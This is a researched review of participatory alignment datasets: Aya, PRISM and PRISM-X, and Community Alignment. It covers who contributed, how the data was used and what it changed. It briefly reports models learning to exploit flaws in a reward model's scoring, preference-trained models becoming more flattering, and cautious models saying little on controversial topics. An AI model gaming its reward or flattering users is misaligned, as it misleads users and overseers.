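The organisers prioritised the 101 languages already covered by mT5, the Google model they planned to train. Contributors could add other languages by writing enough in them. Wolof, for example, wasn't among the 101 but is in the final dataset.

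The main task was to write a prompt and its answer from scratch. Singh and colleagues asked contributors for material that reflected their culture, literature, history and region. One Malay prompt is "Apakah nasi lemak?" ("What is nasi lemak?"). According to the answer, it is a traditional Malay dish eaten in Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and parts of Indonesia. Cooks prepare the rice with coconut milk to make it richer, and sometimes add pandan leaves for their aroma.

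Other published examples are questions about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival, how many nests a pigeon tower in the Iranian town of Meybod holds (4,000) and what artificial intelligence is. A web crawl might well miss the first two, which cover facts about a custom and a place. None of the seven examples that Singh and colleagues print is about what someone ought to do. A model could learn all seven and still advise Emily, the dinner guest in India, to pass the salt with her left hand.

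Values enter the dataset less directly through choices about politeness. Yoruba has a pronoun that can mean "they" or show respect to one person, so anyone writing an answer has to decide how formal to be. Singh and colleagues let contributors make such choices according to the norms of their own community. Contributors who were unsure were told to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model. In 2023 many people would have thought of ChatGPT, so this advice may have made some answers sound more like existing chatbots.

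Many contributors had never seen instruction data, so the site also gave them existing pairs to correct. The team made about a million of these by translating 100 examples from each of 19 public datasets with NLLB, Meta's translation model. Others came from older instruction data and from other contributors. Contributors gave each pair a thumbs up or down, then edited it if needed. The organisers particularly wanted them to expand one-word answers, and edited answers were 25% longer on average.

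Other contributors then rated the edited pair against the earlier version on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). If they rated it below 5, they could edit the pair again.

Contributors earned two points for writing an original pair. They could earn up to three for working on an existing pair, with one point each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer. A public leaderboard ranked contributors daily, weekly and overall, and a Discord bot posted each day's top ten. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing.

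Points of this kind reward quantity. Halfway through, the organisers introduced a score that also took account of other contributors' ratings:

$$\text{Aya Score} = \max(0,\ \hat{Q} - 3) \times E + \frac{T_+}{T} \times C$$

Here $E$ is the number of pairs a person edited and $\hat{Q}$ is the average rating of those edits. $C$ is the number of original pairs they wrote, and $T_+/T$ is the share of ratings on those originals that were positive. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 100 originals with 80% positive ratings would score 180. Edits that averaged a 3 added nothing to the score, because a 3 means no noticeable difference.

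Volunteers made more contributions and wrote longer answers after the change. Longer answers help a model learn to write fluently in a language that has little text. But raters tended to prefer longer pairs (a modest correlation of 0.27), so the score probably rewarded length as well as quality.

Ratings determined people's rank on the leaderboard but not what went into the dataset. Singh and colleagues included every original pair in any language with at least 50 contributions. They included an edited pair if it differed from the earlier version by at least five character insertions, deletions or substitutions, so adding "Yes, " to the start of an answer would have been enough.

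The organisers wrote in the guidelines that original pairs should not come from language models, but they set no such rule for edits, where they most wanted longer answers. ChatGPT was available throughout the project and could write the full, correct paragraphs that the guidelines called for in seconds. Singh and colleagues relied on peer review and manual checks, which can't reliably detect fluent AI writing. The chatbots of 2023 wrote many small languages badly, so volunteers probably found the rule easier to follow in Malagasy than in Portuguese.

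### How much of the dataset people wrote

About two thirds of the pairs are original writing. The rest are edits, and some of those began as machine output.

| Where the pair came from | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edit of another contributor's pair | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edit of an existing dataset fitted into a template | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edit of a machine translation | 7,757 | 3.8% |
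| Edit of a pair from xP3, an older instruction set | 2,859 | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up about 11% of the dataset. In the translated pairs, a person may have rewritten everything or fixed a single word, and both count as human work. Edits of contributors' own pairs lead to double counting, because the dataset includes both the original and the edited version. Without the edited versions, the total falls to about 160,000.

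Even so, contributors rated the original writing much higher than the older data. Of their votes on Aya originals, 81% were positive, compared with 50% for xP3, which other researchers had built by fitting existing datasets into fixed templates. The raters belonged to the same project as the writers, so they weren't impartial. But loyalty alone is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap, particularly since many xP3 answers are only a word or two long.

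The Aya Collection is a separate resource with 513 million items in 114 languages. Software produced nearly all of them. The team fitted 44 existing datasets into templates, which fluent speakers wrote, and machine-translated 19 more. One Telugu template is a question about how to make a dish, and software fills in the names and recipes of hundreds of dishes. Cohere also distributes the Aya Dataset as part of the Collection, where it makes up about 0.04% of the items.

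The translated part has the faults that commissioned writing is meant to avoid. In one English question, the reader has to pick the species of fish from "Bleak or Weary". A bleak is a small river fish, but NLLB's Spanish version gives the choices as "discouraged" and "tired". Professionals hired by Cohere to correct 200 translated test prompts in six languages changed 41% of the Arabic prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones.

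Researchers sometimes confuse the Aya Dataset with the Aya Collection. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes its test questions as part of the Aya Dataset, but they come from a set that Singh and colleagues list among the Collection's machine translations. A paper that reports training on "Aya data" may therefore have used very little text written by volunteers.

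### Who took part

By the end, 2,997 people in 119 countries had registered, 346 of them in India. The dataset's documentation credits 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, so perhaps a third of those who registered had no work in the final version. Contributors were active on about five days on average, mostly soon after joining.

Men made up 68.1% of registered users and women 28.5%, and more than two thirds of users were between 18 and 35. That is far from a representative sample of any language community. Young men can explain what nasi lemak is as well as anyone, but they may know less about childbirth customs or how a grandmother expects a visitor to address her. Some contributors wrote with their grandparents, which the age figures don't capture.

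The organisers had planned for 42 European languages and 14 African ones, but Africa supplied 27.4% of contributions and Asia 58.8%, leaving 13.8% for the rest of the world. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, had the most pairs, with 14,597, and Kurdish had the fewest, with 79. Singh and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps, including how much free time people have, how they feel about sharing data and whether they think existing technology serves their language badly.

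Local organisers probably helped too. The project had 84 "Language Ambassadors", native speakers who recruited contributors and led group writing sessions. The Telugu ambassador's group added as many Sathakams as it could find. These are traditional poems that children learn at school, and chatbots of the time could provide little information about the form. The Malagasy ambassador planned events where participants would use the data to build voice-to-text apps for people who can't read.

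The median language had only 15 contributors, and in 12 languages at most five people wrote everything. One person wrote all of the Zulu data and another wrote all of the Sindhi, though millions of people speak each language. Anything a model learns about Zulu manners from the Aya Dataset therefore reflects one volunteer's upbringing and taste.

Relying on a few people also means that one person's mistakes affect more of the data. One contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic, nearly 2% of the dataset, without understanding the format. This person used part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no instruction.

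A larger group of volunteers can still miss many of a language's regions and dialects. Singh and colleagues warn that French data might cover the history and food of France but include little about Quebec, Togo or Senegal. They found no contributions in the regional dialects of Malaysia.

The project lost some of its contributors to war. Burmese started well, with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and contributions stopped suddenly. The project's ambassador for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict. Power cuts and poor connections ended some volunteers' video meetings early. The organisers could not deliver thank-you gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. A project that depends on people's free time and electricity will tend to collect the least data where both are scarce, and some of the communities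 that AI serves worst are in such places.

The volunteers received no wages, while the professionals who corrected the translated test prompts earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour. Cohere released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets any company use it commercially for free. Birhane and colleagues worried about this arrangement in Masakhane's case, except that here an AI company ran the project. However, contributors knew what they were writing for, and many said they wanted their language to have a place in the digital economy, a goal that free commercial use supports.

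### What volunteers' writing added to the Aya model

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot that Cohere For AI trained on this material. It has 13 billion parameters and follows instructions in 101 languages. The researchers built it on mT5 because no other open model had been pretrained on so many languages, though they acknowledge that mT5 was already old and weaker than newer models. They had to leave out Wolof because mT5 was not pretrained on it.

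That left 199,500 volunteer pairs in a pool of 203 million items. Most of the pool came from an extended version of xP3, but it also included the Collection's templated and translated data, other public datasets and 6.8 million synthetic items. To make the synthetic items, the team took prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, used Cohere's Command model to answer them in English, and machine-translated the results into 93 languages.

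Training used 25 million samples from this pool. If each volunteer pair appeared once, the Aya Dataset would make up 0.7% of them according to the paper, or closer to 0.8% by division. The team had to repeat the pairs to give the dataset more weight. A 25% share is 6.25 million samples, so each pair appears about 31 times.

Üstün and colleagues compared three mixes, each favoring a different kind of data. The table shows their make-up and average scores (higher is better).

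| | Human-heavy mix | Template-heavy mix | Translation-heavy mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the Aya Dataset | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Appearances of each volunteer pair | 31 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Share from machine-translated sets | 45% | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy on kinds of task not in training | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Translation into English | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translation from English | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
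| Summarising | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The team chose the translation-heavy mix for the final model. The model trained on it was much better at translating into English and also did better on open-ended requests such as brainstorming. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers won 47% of comparisons with the template-heavy model's and lost 31%. The human-heavy model was not included in that comparison, although the volunteers had mostly written open-ended answers.

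Üstün and colleagues conclude that the human-heavy mix generally performed worst. They attribute this to the dataset's small size rather than its quality, because a model that sees the same items more than 30 times may start to memorise them instead of learning from them. That explanation is plausible, but the scores support a milder conclusion about the mix's performance. In the averages above, the human-heavy mix is never alone in last place. It came last on three of the four task types that make up the accuracy score, by less than a point each time, and first on the fourth.

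The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the volunteers' writing, because each mix changes the share of all six sources at once. Even the translation-heavy mix repeats each volunteer pair about 12 times. A fairer comparison would keep everything else the same and add 200,000 human-written pairs in one run and 200,000 translated pairs in another. The tests also favor other sources. They measure skills such as translation and summarising, which make up much of the templated data, and none covers local food, festivals or manners.

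Üstün and colleagues added the sources in stages, and GPT-4 chose the model's open-ended answers more often after each addition, including when they added the volunteers' pairs. Most of the gain on the multiple-choice tasks had come earlier, from the templates and from removing poor data.

That removal also relied on human judgment. Reviewers read the templates in xP3 and rejected half of the English ones and more than a third of the others, often because the answers were empty or very short. Deleting a bad template removes every item built on it, so a fluent speaker can improve the data more in a few hours by reviewing templates than by writing new pairs.

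In 77% of cases, professional judges in seven languages preferred the finished model's answers to those of a version trained only on the extended xP3. They also complained of repetition, odd word choices and, particularly in Russian and Serbian, bad grammar. Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors in the training data caused much of this.

The synthetic data seems to have shaped the model's values as well. When the team told the model to turn down harmful requests, it refused 88% of them across languages, and the refusals often included a statement that Cohere had trained it, which no volunteer had reason to write. Üstün and colleagues infer that the model learned how to refuse from Command's translated answers. If so, speakers of 93 languages got a model that follows a Canadian company's ideas about what to refuse and how to apologise for it, rather than ideas from their own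 communities, whose contributors had supplied poems and recipes.

### How later models replaced volunteers with other models

Cohere's next model, Aya 23, dropped most of the languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* reports that the team had found that adding so many languages hurt performance, and chose to cover 23 in more depth. The paper also lists the Aya Dataset as training data for Aya 23, but it is a weak source on this point because it confuses the Dataset with the Collection.

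*Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents the model that followed, which covers the same 23 languages. None of them is classified as low-resource in the Aya Dataset. Malagasy, the language with the most volunteer pairs, is missing, and so are Igbo, Yoruba and Zulu. More than half of the volunteer pairs used in the first Aya model were in low-resource languages, so most of the pairs have no direct use in a model that covers only these 23.

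Cohere also changed its method, training a pool of models on different groups of languages and having all of them answer each prompt. A reward model, trained to score answers, then picked the best one for instruction tuning. For preference tuning, Cohere used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. The new model then wrote several fresh answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and Cohere ran DPO again on the results. Cohere stopped after three rounds because further rounds brought little improvement and sometimes taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

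Nobody writes an answer or chooses between two answers in these steps. The reward model may have been trained on human choices, but it is internal to Cohere, so outsiders can't tell whose choices those were. This matters for the values a model learns, because the reward model determines which of several polite, fluent answers in Hindi or Arabic it should imitate.

The prompts can be second-hand too. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024), the study behind the pooling method, took 10,000 prompts from an English preference dataset and machine-translated them so that each existed in seven languages. A Turkish model trained this way learns to answer questions that someone asked in English. It would get good practice at explaining photosynthesis in Turkish, for example, but would have few chances to learn what Turkish speakers would ask.

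The change worked by Cohere's measures. Dang and colleagues report that training on the selected synthetic answers raised the smaller model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 by about 9 points compared with Aya 23, and that preference tuning added another 7. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the prompts were translated from English, so the win rates are weak evidence about local knowledge. The team also used exam questions written locally in 44 languages, and reports gains over Aya 23 of up to 16% on tests of language understanding. Synthetic data evidently doesn't stop a model from learning what local schools teach, but these tests don't measure manners or opinions.

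Volunteers' writing may still play some part. Cohere's *Aya Expanse* documentation links to the multilingual instruction data "used for development of these models", which appears to mean the earlier Aya releases, but Dang and colleagues don't mention this data in their recipe. Most likely, nearly all of the instruction and preference tuning used synthetic data, while the volunteers' pairs helped with earlier models and experiments. People still contributed to testing, with paid professionals and community members correcting the translations in one of the main benchmarks.

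The Aya family of models began as an effort to serve neglected languages, but TinyAya, a more recent member with 3.35 billion parameters, still has the usual weakness in languages with less data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that it did best in the languages with the most data and underperformed in those with little or a moderate amount. The comparison doesn't identify a cause, though small models have less capacity for many languages.

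Other developers have used the Aya Dataset for languages that Cohere's own models dropped or that few volunteers wrote in. *BYOL* (2026), which adapts language models to Chichewa and Māori, found 688 Chichewa pairs in the dataset. It added 10,196 more by machine-translating volunteers' pairs from English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The Aya portion of its Māori training data consists entirely of such translations.

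## PRISM: 1,500 people from 75 countries rate chatbot answers

PRISM collected data on people's values, whereas the volunteers behind the Aya Dataset mostly wrote about facts, customs and recipes. In November and December 2023, PRISM's contributors talked to chatbots about subjects such as abortion, religion and immigration, and rated the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published the ratings with a profile of each contributor in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, so anyone can check which answers each contributor preferred.

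Earlier preference data came from far fewer people. In one early Anthropic dataset, 28 people living in the United States gave more than 80% of the feedback. The PRISM project's website presents its dataset as a response to this narrow sampling, since hundreds of millions of people now use models trained on such feedback.

### From survey to ratings

Contributors first filled in a survey, where they described their values in two to five sentences. Many named honesty, hard work or empathy. They also wrote a short set of rules for an AI, which Kirk and colleagues call a constitution. In a box for other wishes, one contributor asked for a model that is "sensitive to indigenous view", and another for one that would "reflect Western cultural norms".

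Contributors also used sliders in the survey to rate how much various traits matter in an AI. They largely agreed that it should be factual and helpful, and both traits averaged 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it should reflect their own values or culture, which projects like this one tend to assume people want. That trait averaged only 54, with answers spread across the whole scale.

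Each contributor was then supposed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. They opened each one with a message in their own words. Up to four models answered, drawn at random from 21 that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The contributor rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier numbers.

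The conversation then continued with only the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each further message. The contributor rated these answers in the same way. Afterwards, contributors used more sliders to show why they had preferred that model. These reasons correlated only weakly with the traits they had called important in the survey. Finally, they wrote feedback on the conversation, averaging 29 words.

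The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour, which came to roughly £14,850 across all participants. Because 104 people stopped after the survey, the 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers come from the remaining 1,396.

Fourteen people, half of them religious, opened a conversation by asking whether God exists. Flan-T5, a small model, answered only "yes". Three contributors scored that answer 71, 17 and 17.

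Such overlaps are rare because contributors chose their own questions. In 40 cases, at least two people rated an identical answer to an identical message, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person received the same answer twice, the scores differed by only 6 points. This suggests that the disagreement between people is more than slider noise, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The duplicates usually appeared side by side, so it was easy to notice that they matched. Some people also rate everything more generously than others, and many of the messages were just greetings.

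To use the ratings for DPO, a developer has to turn them into pairs, and four answers to an opening message give six pairs. Later turns are less useful because both answers come from the same model and tend to be similar. The slider both recorded a contributor's judgment and determined which model they would talk to next. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given an offensive model a high score because they expected a more entertaining conversation.

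### Where the contributors came from

Kirk and colleagues recruited all participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, so the team aimed for 300 people in each country, matched on age, ethnicity and gender. Attackers twice overloaded PRISM's website, and Prolific gave some of the interrupted participants' places to other people. Those who had been interrupted could still return and finish, which helped bring the totals to 386 for the US study and 341 for the UK study.

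The American group had too many white and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues therefore selected subsets of 243 people for the UK and 230 for the US, in which each demographic group's share is within about 7 percentage points of the census. The British subset still has few older people, and neither subset is matched on education, income or politics.

Another 31 studies covered the rest of the world, with equal numbers of men and women where possible. Participants had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born. All 6,584 Prolific workers in Africa who met these conditions lived in South Africa. The one study for Asia recruited 18 people.

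The 75 countries in descriptions of PRISM are the contributors' countries of birth. Contributors lived in only 38 countries, and none lived in 40 of the 75. Those 40 appear only because some contributors turned out to live outside their country of birth, although the team had tried to screen out such people.

| Country | Contributors born there | Contributors living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 |
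| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 |
| South Africa | 91 | 86 |
| Mexico | 69 | 67 |
| Israel | 47 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 11 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 |

Nineteen emigrants can't represent Nigeria's more than 200 million people, though someone who grew up in Lagos and now lives in London can still tell a developer a lot about Nigerian manners. PRISM also has no participants who were living in India or China.

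Kirk and colleagues acknowledge these limits. About 65% of contributors were white, 59% had a university degree and 99% of the text is in English. Only 31 contributors described themselves as Muslim and five as Hindu. All were crowdworkers, whose reasons for taking part may differ from other people's. PRISM's sample is close to representative in only two countries, whose people AI developers already consult most.

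The team also calls participation in PRISM thin because contributors have no power over the models that companies release. It describes this arrangement as "participation as work", a term from Sloane and colleagues.

### Checking for AI-written text

The survey instructions strongly discouraged contributors from using a chatbot to write their answers. Kirk and colleagues appealed to people's honesty, explained that the research depended on human answers, and warned that they wouldn't pay for AI-written ones. They did not install software to prevent chatbot use.

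The team did check for AI-written text afterwards, on a small scale. One member read 100 randomly chosen texts, 25 each from the descriptions of values, the rules for an AI, the opening messages and the written feedback, and judged that people had written all of them. The team also ran an AI-text detector on the 46 texts longer than 50 words. It gave 35 at most a 1% chance of being AI-written, and a second reader judged that people had written the other 11. Those 11 included a comment on dinner suggestions, ending "Not everything is US based", that the detector had rated 88% likely to be AI-written.

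This check helps, but it covers only 100 of about 38,000 texts. Finding no AI writing in 100 texts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% even if the readers could always recognise it, which nobody can. The better reason for confidence is that contributors had little to gain from using AI. Their messages averaged 13 words, and moving a slider takes less effort than asking a chatbot for a rating. In 2023, only 7% of them used language models every day.

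### Who raises which subjects

Kirk and colleagues used the dataset for three case studies. For the first, they used software to sort the opening messages into 22 subjects, which left about 30% unsorted. They then estimated how much a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the probability of raising each subject, holding the other traits and the type of conversation constant.

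Of 638 such estimates, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and less about relationships and finding a job. Black contributors raised climate change less often than white contributors did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

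These differences are real but small. Identity and conversation type together explained an average of only 3% of the variation in whether someone raised a subject, so knowing a person's age, religion and region does little to help a developer predict what that person will ask.

PRISM's regional labels can also be misleading. Of its Middle Eastern contributors, 94% were born in Israel. The Middle Eastern group was much more likely to bring up the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun weeks earlier, but we can learn almost nothing from this about Egyptians or Jordanians, or about how Palestinians would have framed the war.

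### How model rankings move

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models and checked whether the order depended on who was rating. They treated each pair of answers to an opening message as a contest and counted scores within five points of each other as a tie.

Their method can be pictured as a person who uses one chatbot and keeps getting offers of another, chosen at random. The person switches with a probability equal to the share of contests that the new model won against the old one. A model's score $\pi_j$ is the share of time that this person would spend with it in the long run, which satisfies

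$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from model $i$ to model $j$ at each step, and $P_{ii}$ is the probability of staying at model $i$. Unlike a count of wins, the score gives a model more credit for beating strong models, and it doesn't depend on how often each model appeared.

The models' ranking changed with the subject and with who was rating. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven among Asians, and a small Mistral model rose seven among Africans.

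The regional shifts are weaker evidence than they look because PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, most of the latter in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that with 100 people drawn at random from the whole dataset, chance could put almost any of the top ten models first. A ranking based on a few dozen raters, which is common in AI research, may therefore mostly reflect who happened to take part.

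Style affected the ratings too. An extra 100 characters raised an answer's score by about 2.7 points and a refusal lowered it by 9, but length, refusals and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. OpenAI's models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, often on coding and other practical tasks. This may be partly because PRISM's contributors asked about controversial subjects, on which cautious models tend to write little.

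### Choosing one model for everyone

The third case study was a thought experiment in which a small group chooses a chatbot that everyone must use. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups from the American contributors, picked the model that each group had rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the American sample had rated it. Some groups came from the whole sample and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

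Larger groups usually made better choices, because a group of ten can easily settle on a model that few others like. For the American sample as a whole, groups of 100 men chose worse than groups of 100 drawn from everyone in it.

The choices made by groups of 100 white people had a slightly better average rating across all Americans in the dataset than those of the mixed groups, but they left non-white contributors worse off. White people made up most of the sample, so a gain for them can outweigh a loss for everyone else in the average, and a developer who checked only the average would miss that loss.

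No model came close to being everyone's first choice. When the most popular model appeared beside three others picked at random, Americans chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The share who would prefer it to all 20 other models must be lower.

Kirk and colleagues chose among existing models for this experiment and didn't train any. The makers of those models had already decided how each should behave, so the results may understate what happens when a narrow group's ratings shape a model directly. The groups are also small, and the experiment can't separate differences in taste from differences in what people talked about. The British sample gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the findings are due to chance.

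### Training on PRISM two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the contributors returned to judge models trained on PRISM's ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, started with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and made two new versions. For the pooled version, they used ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings together. For the personal version, they also learned a code for each contributor, a set of numbers that the model receives before the person's message. Training minimised

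$$\alpha L_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{shared}}$$

where $L_{\text{own}}$ is the DPO loss with the contributor's own code, $L_{\text{shared}}$ is the loss with a generic code for people the model hasn't met, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

The returning contributors talked to both versions, to the original Llama, and to a Llama model with a written profile of them in its instructions, without knowing which was which.

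| Model | How often people chose its first answer | Average rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal version | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled version | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | |
| Llama with a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

PRISM is therefore large enough to be useful for training, at least for a small model, because the ratings of about 1,400 people changed the model's behavior enough for users to notice. Most of the gain came from the pooled data, and the personal codes added only about 1.5 points.

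It is less clear that the models learned anyone's values, because ratings reflect whatever pleases people in the moment, and manners or convictions are only part of that. The trained versions wrote longer answers, and people chose longer answers more often. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal version kept a lead over the original, but much of the pooled version's lead disappeared. According to an AI grader, training also made the models more specific, more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and contributors favored all three traits. The researchers didn't test whether Mexican contributors, for example, got answers closer to Mexican norms.

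When contributors were shown the rules they had written for an AI two years earlier, in 2023, 92% agreed that the text still reflected what they wanted. People may be reluctant to disown their own words, and 47% made edits, but most of the edits were small. If this stability is typical, a developer won't need to commission such statements again every year. Over the same two years, the share of this group using AI models daily rose from 5% to 32%, so asking contributors not to use a chatbot would offer less protection against AI-written text now than it did in 2023.

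Kirk and colleagues also tested whether AI could have replaced the contributors. They gave GPT-4o each person's profile and asked it to play that person in the same experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. It identified a person's favorite model 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

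The simulated people also avoided subjects that the real ones raised, such as abortion, British immigration and Israel. GPT-4o is an old model and the team used a simple method, so a newer simulation would probably do better. Still, a developer who relied on this simulation would have lost much of the disagreement that PRISM was designed to record.

### What other researchers found lacking

Most other recent work uses PRISM to test methods for adapting a model to individual users. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this field, notes that PRISM covers many countries and includes detailed information about each person. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it to test a form of DPO that lets the strength of preferences vary between people.

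The most common complaint is that each person contributed too little. *EXACT* (2026) counts an average of about 19.5 comparisons per user, and only about 10 for some. That is very little data for learning someone's taste, let alone their values. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions people might want answered differently, and pairs of answers on which AI judges disagreed, which left 723 users. Even the best method in *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted users' preferences correctly only 65% of the time.

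*Drift* (2025) adds that people may not have rated answers in line with the profiles they wrote. The weak correlation between the survey and the later ratings suggests this worry is fair. It matters for anyone who hopes to use a description of a person or a community in place of ratings.

Nearly every message in PRISM also has only one rater. If a Chilean contributor gives an answer 20 points, the score may reflect a view common in Chile, that person's own taste or a bad answer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) dealt with the shortage by adding synthetic ratings until each message had 50. This makes the data easier to use, but most of the judgments then come from a model. Another project, SPICA, collected new human judgments on scenarios derived from PRISM, but according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, its raters were all Americans, in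 four groups defined by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities.

*PLURAL* (2026) criticises the dataset's Western slant, noting that it has nine respondents from India, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. If anything, these counts understate the slant, because the respondents from India, Brazil and Malaysia no longer lived in those countries.

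Anyone may reuse what PRISM's contributors wrote, but the licence restricts the models' answers to non-commercial use, and they remain subject to the model makers' terms. DPO needs the answers as well as the ratings, so a company can't simply train its chatbot on PRISM as it could on the Aya Dataset.

More raters and a looser licence would not widen the range of answers people could choose from. The answers came from models that companies had already trained to behave in certain ways, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that they were too similar to reveal some of the values on which people differ.

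## Community Alignment: preference data when models offer too narrow a choice

Contributors can only choose among the candidate responses they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious user may want an answer that draws on their faith, while a secular user may prefer to hear that healing takes time. If all four candidate responses are secular, a religious contributor still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer. Recruiting more religious contributors would only add more records of the same kind.

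In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often language models leave out answers that people want. They surveyed 15,000 people, compared their choices with the answers of 21 models, and tested a simple way to get more varied answers. They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a preference dataset with contributors in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

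### Two dimensions of values

The team described how answers differ in values using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. Agarwal and colleagues used a map with the same two axes and found that models built for India lay far from India's own position.

One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end care more about religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, while people at the secular-rational end care more about reason and individual choice. When a user writes "Help me talk to my mom," a traditional answer advises deference, on the grounds that a parent deserves obedience and gratitude. A secular-rational answer treats the conversation as a problem to solve by gathering information and comparing solutions.

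The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have little trust in outsiders. Those with self-expression values favor personal freedom, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions. For a question about a travel journalist's favorite destinations, the response reflecting survival values lists Singapore and Switzerland because they are safe and stable, while the one reflecting self-expression values lists Berlin, Tokyo and New Orleans for their art and nightlife.

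The researchers had considered four dimensions, including gender roles and individualism. They narrowed the list after a pilot with about 200 people in each country, who judged sample answers and could write their own if none suited them. The two World Values Survey dimensions divided the participants most.

### What 15,000 people chose

YouGov, a polling company, recruited 3,000 adults in each country, representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as planning a budget or writing a wedding toast, and chose one of four short answers written by Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. One was Llama's default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers that varied along one dimension of values, then normally picked one for each end and one in between. Participants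 read everything in their own country's language, except that half of those in India read English instead of Hindi.

About 70% of the requests concerned the two World Values Survey dimensions, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced choice 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression choice 1. Each person's position was their average score on each dimension. Most people were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number in each of the four corners.

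The five countries looked similar, and the dimensions didn't explain the differences between them. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were mundane, whereas the original survey includes questions about God, abortion and national pride. For everyday requests, at least, a chatbot tuned to the average Brazilian's preferences would still suit many Brazilians badly.

The models' answers varied much less. The team gave the same requests to 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They then used GPT-4o to label each answer as more or less traditional, or more or less survival-oriented, than the balanced one. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive.

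Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more survival-oriented, than any model's average, though this doesn't mean they all dislike what chatbots write.

Many people liked the default answer best. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so people had two options at that end of the scale. That is a fair reason, but excluding them also discards evidence that default answers often satisfy people.

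Some of the alternatives were also worse answers. On how to change a flat tyre, the survival answer promised a step-by-step guide but didn't include one, the self-expression answer recommended the job as a meditative process, and only the default explained how to do it. A traditional answer attributed the origin of mitochondria to a "divine hand", which many religious people would find unhelpful as a response to a biology question.

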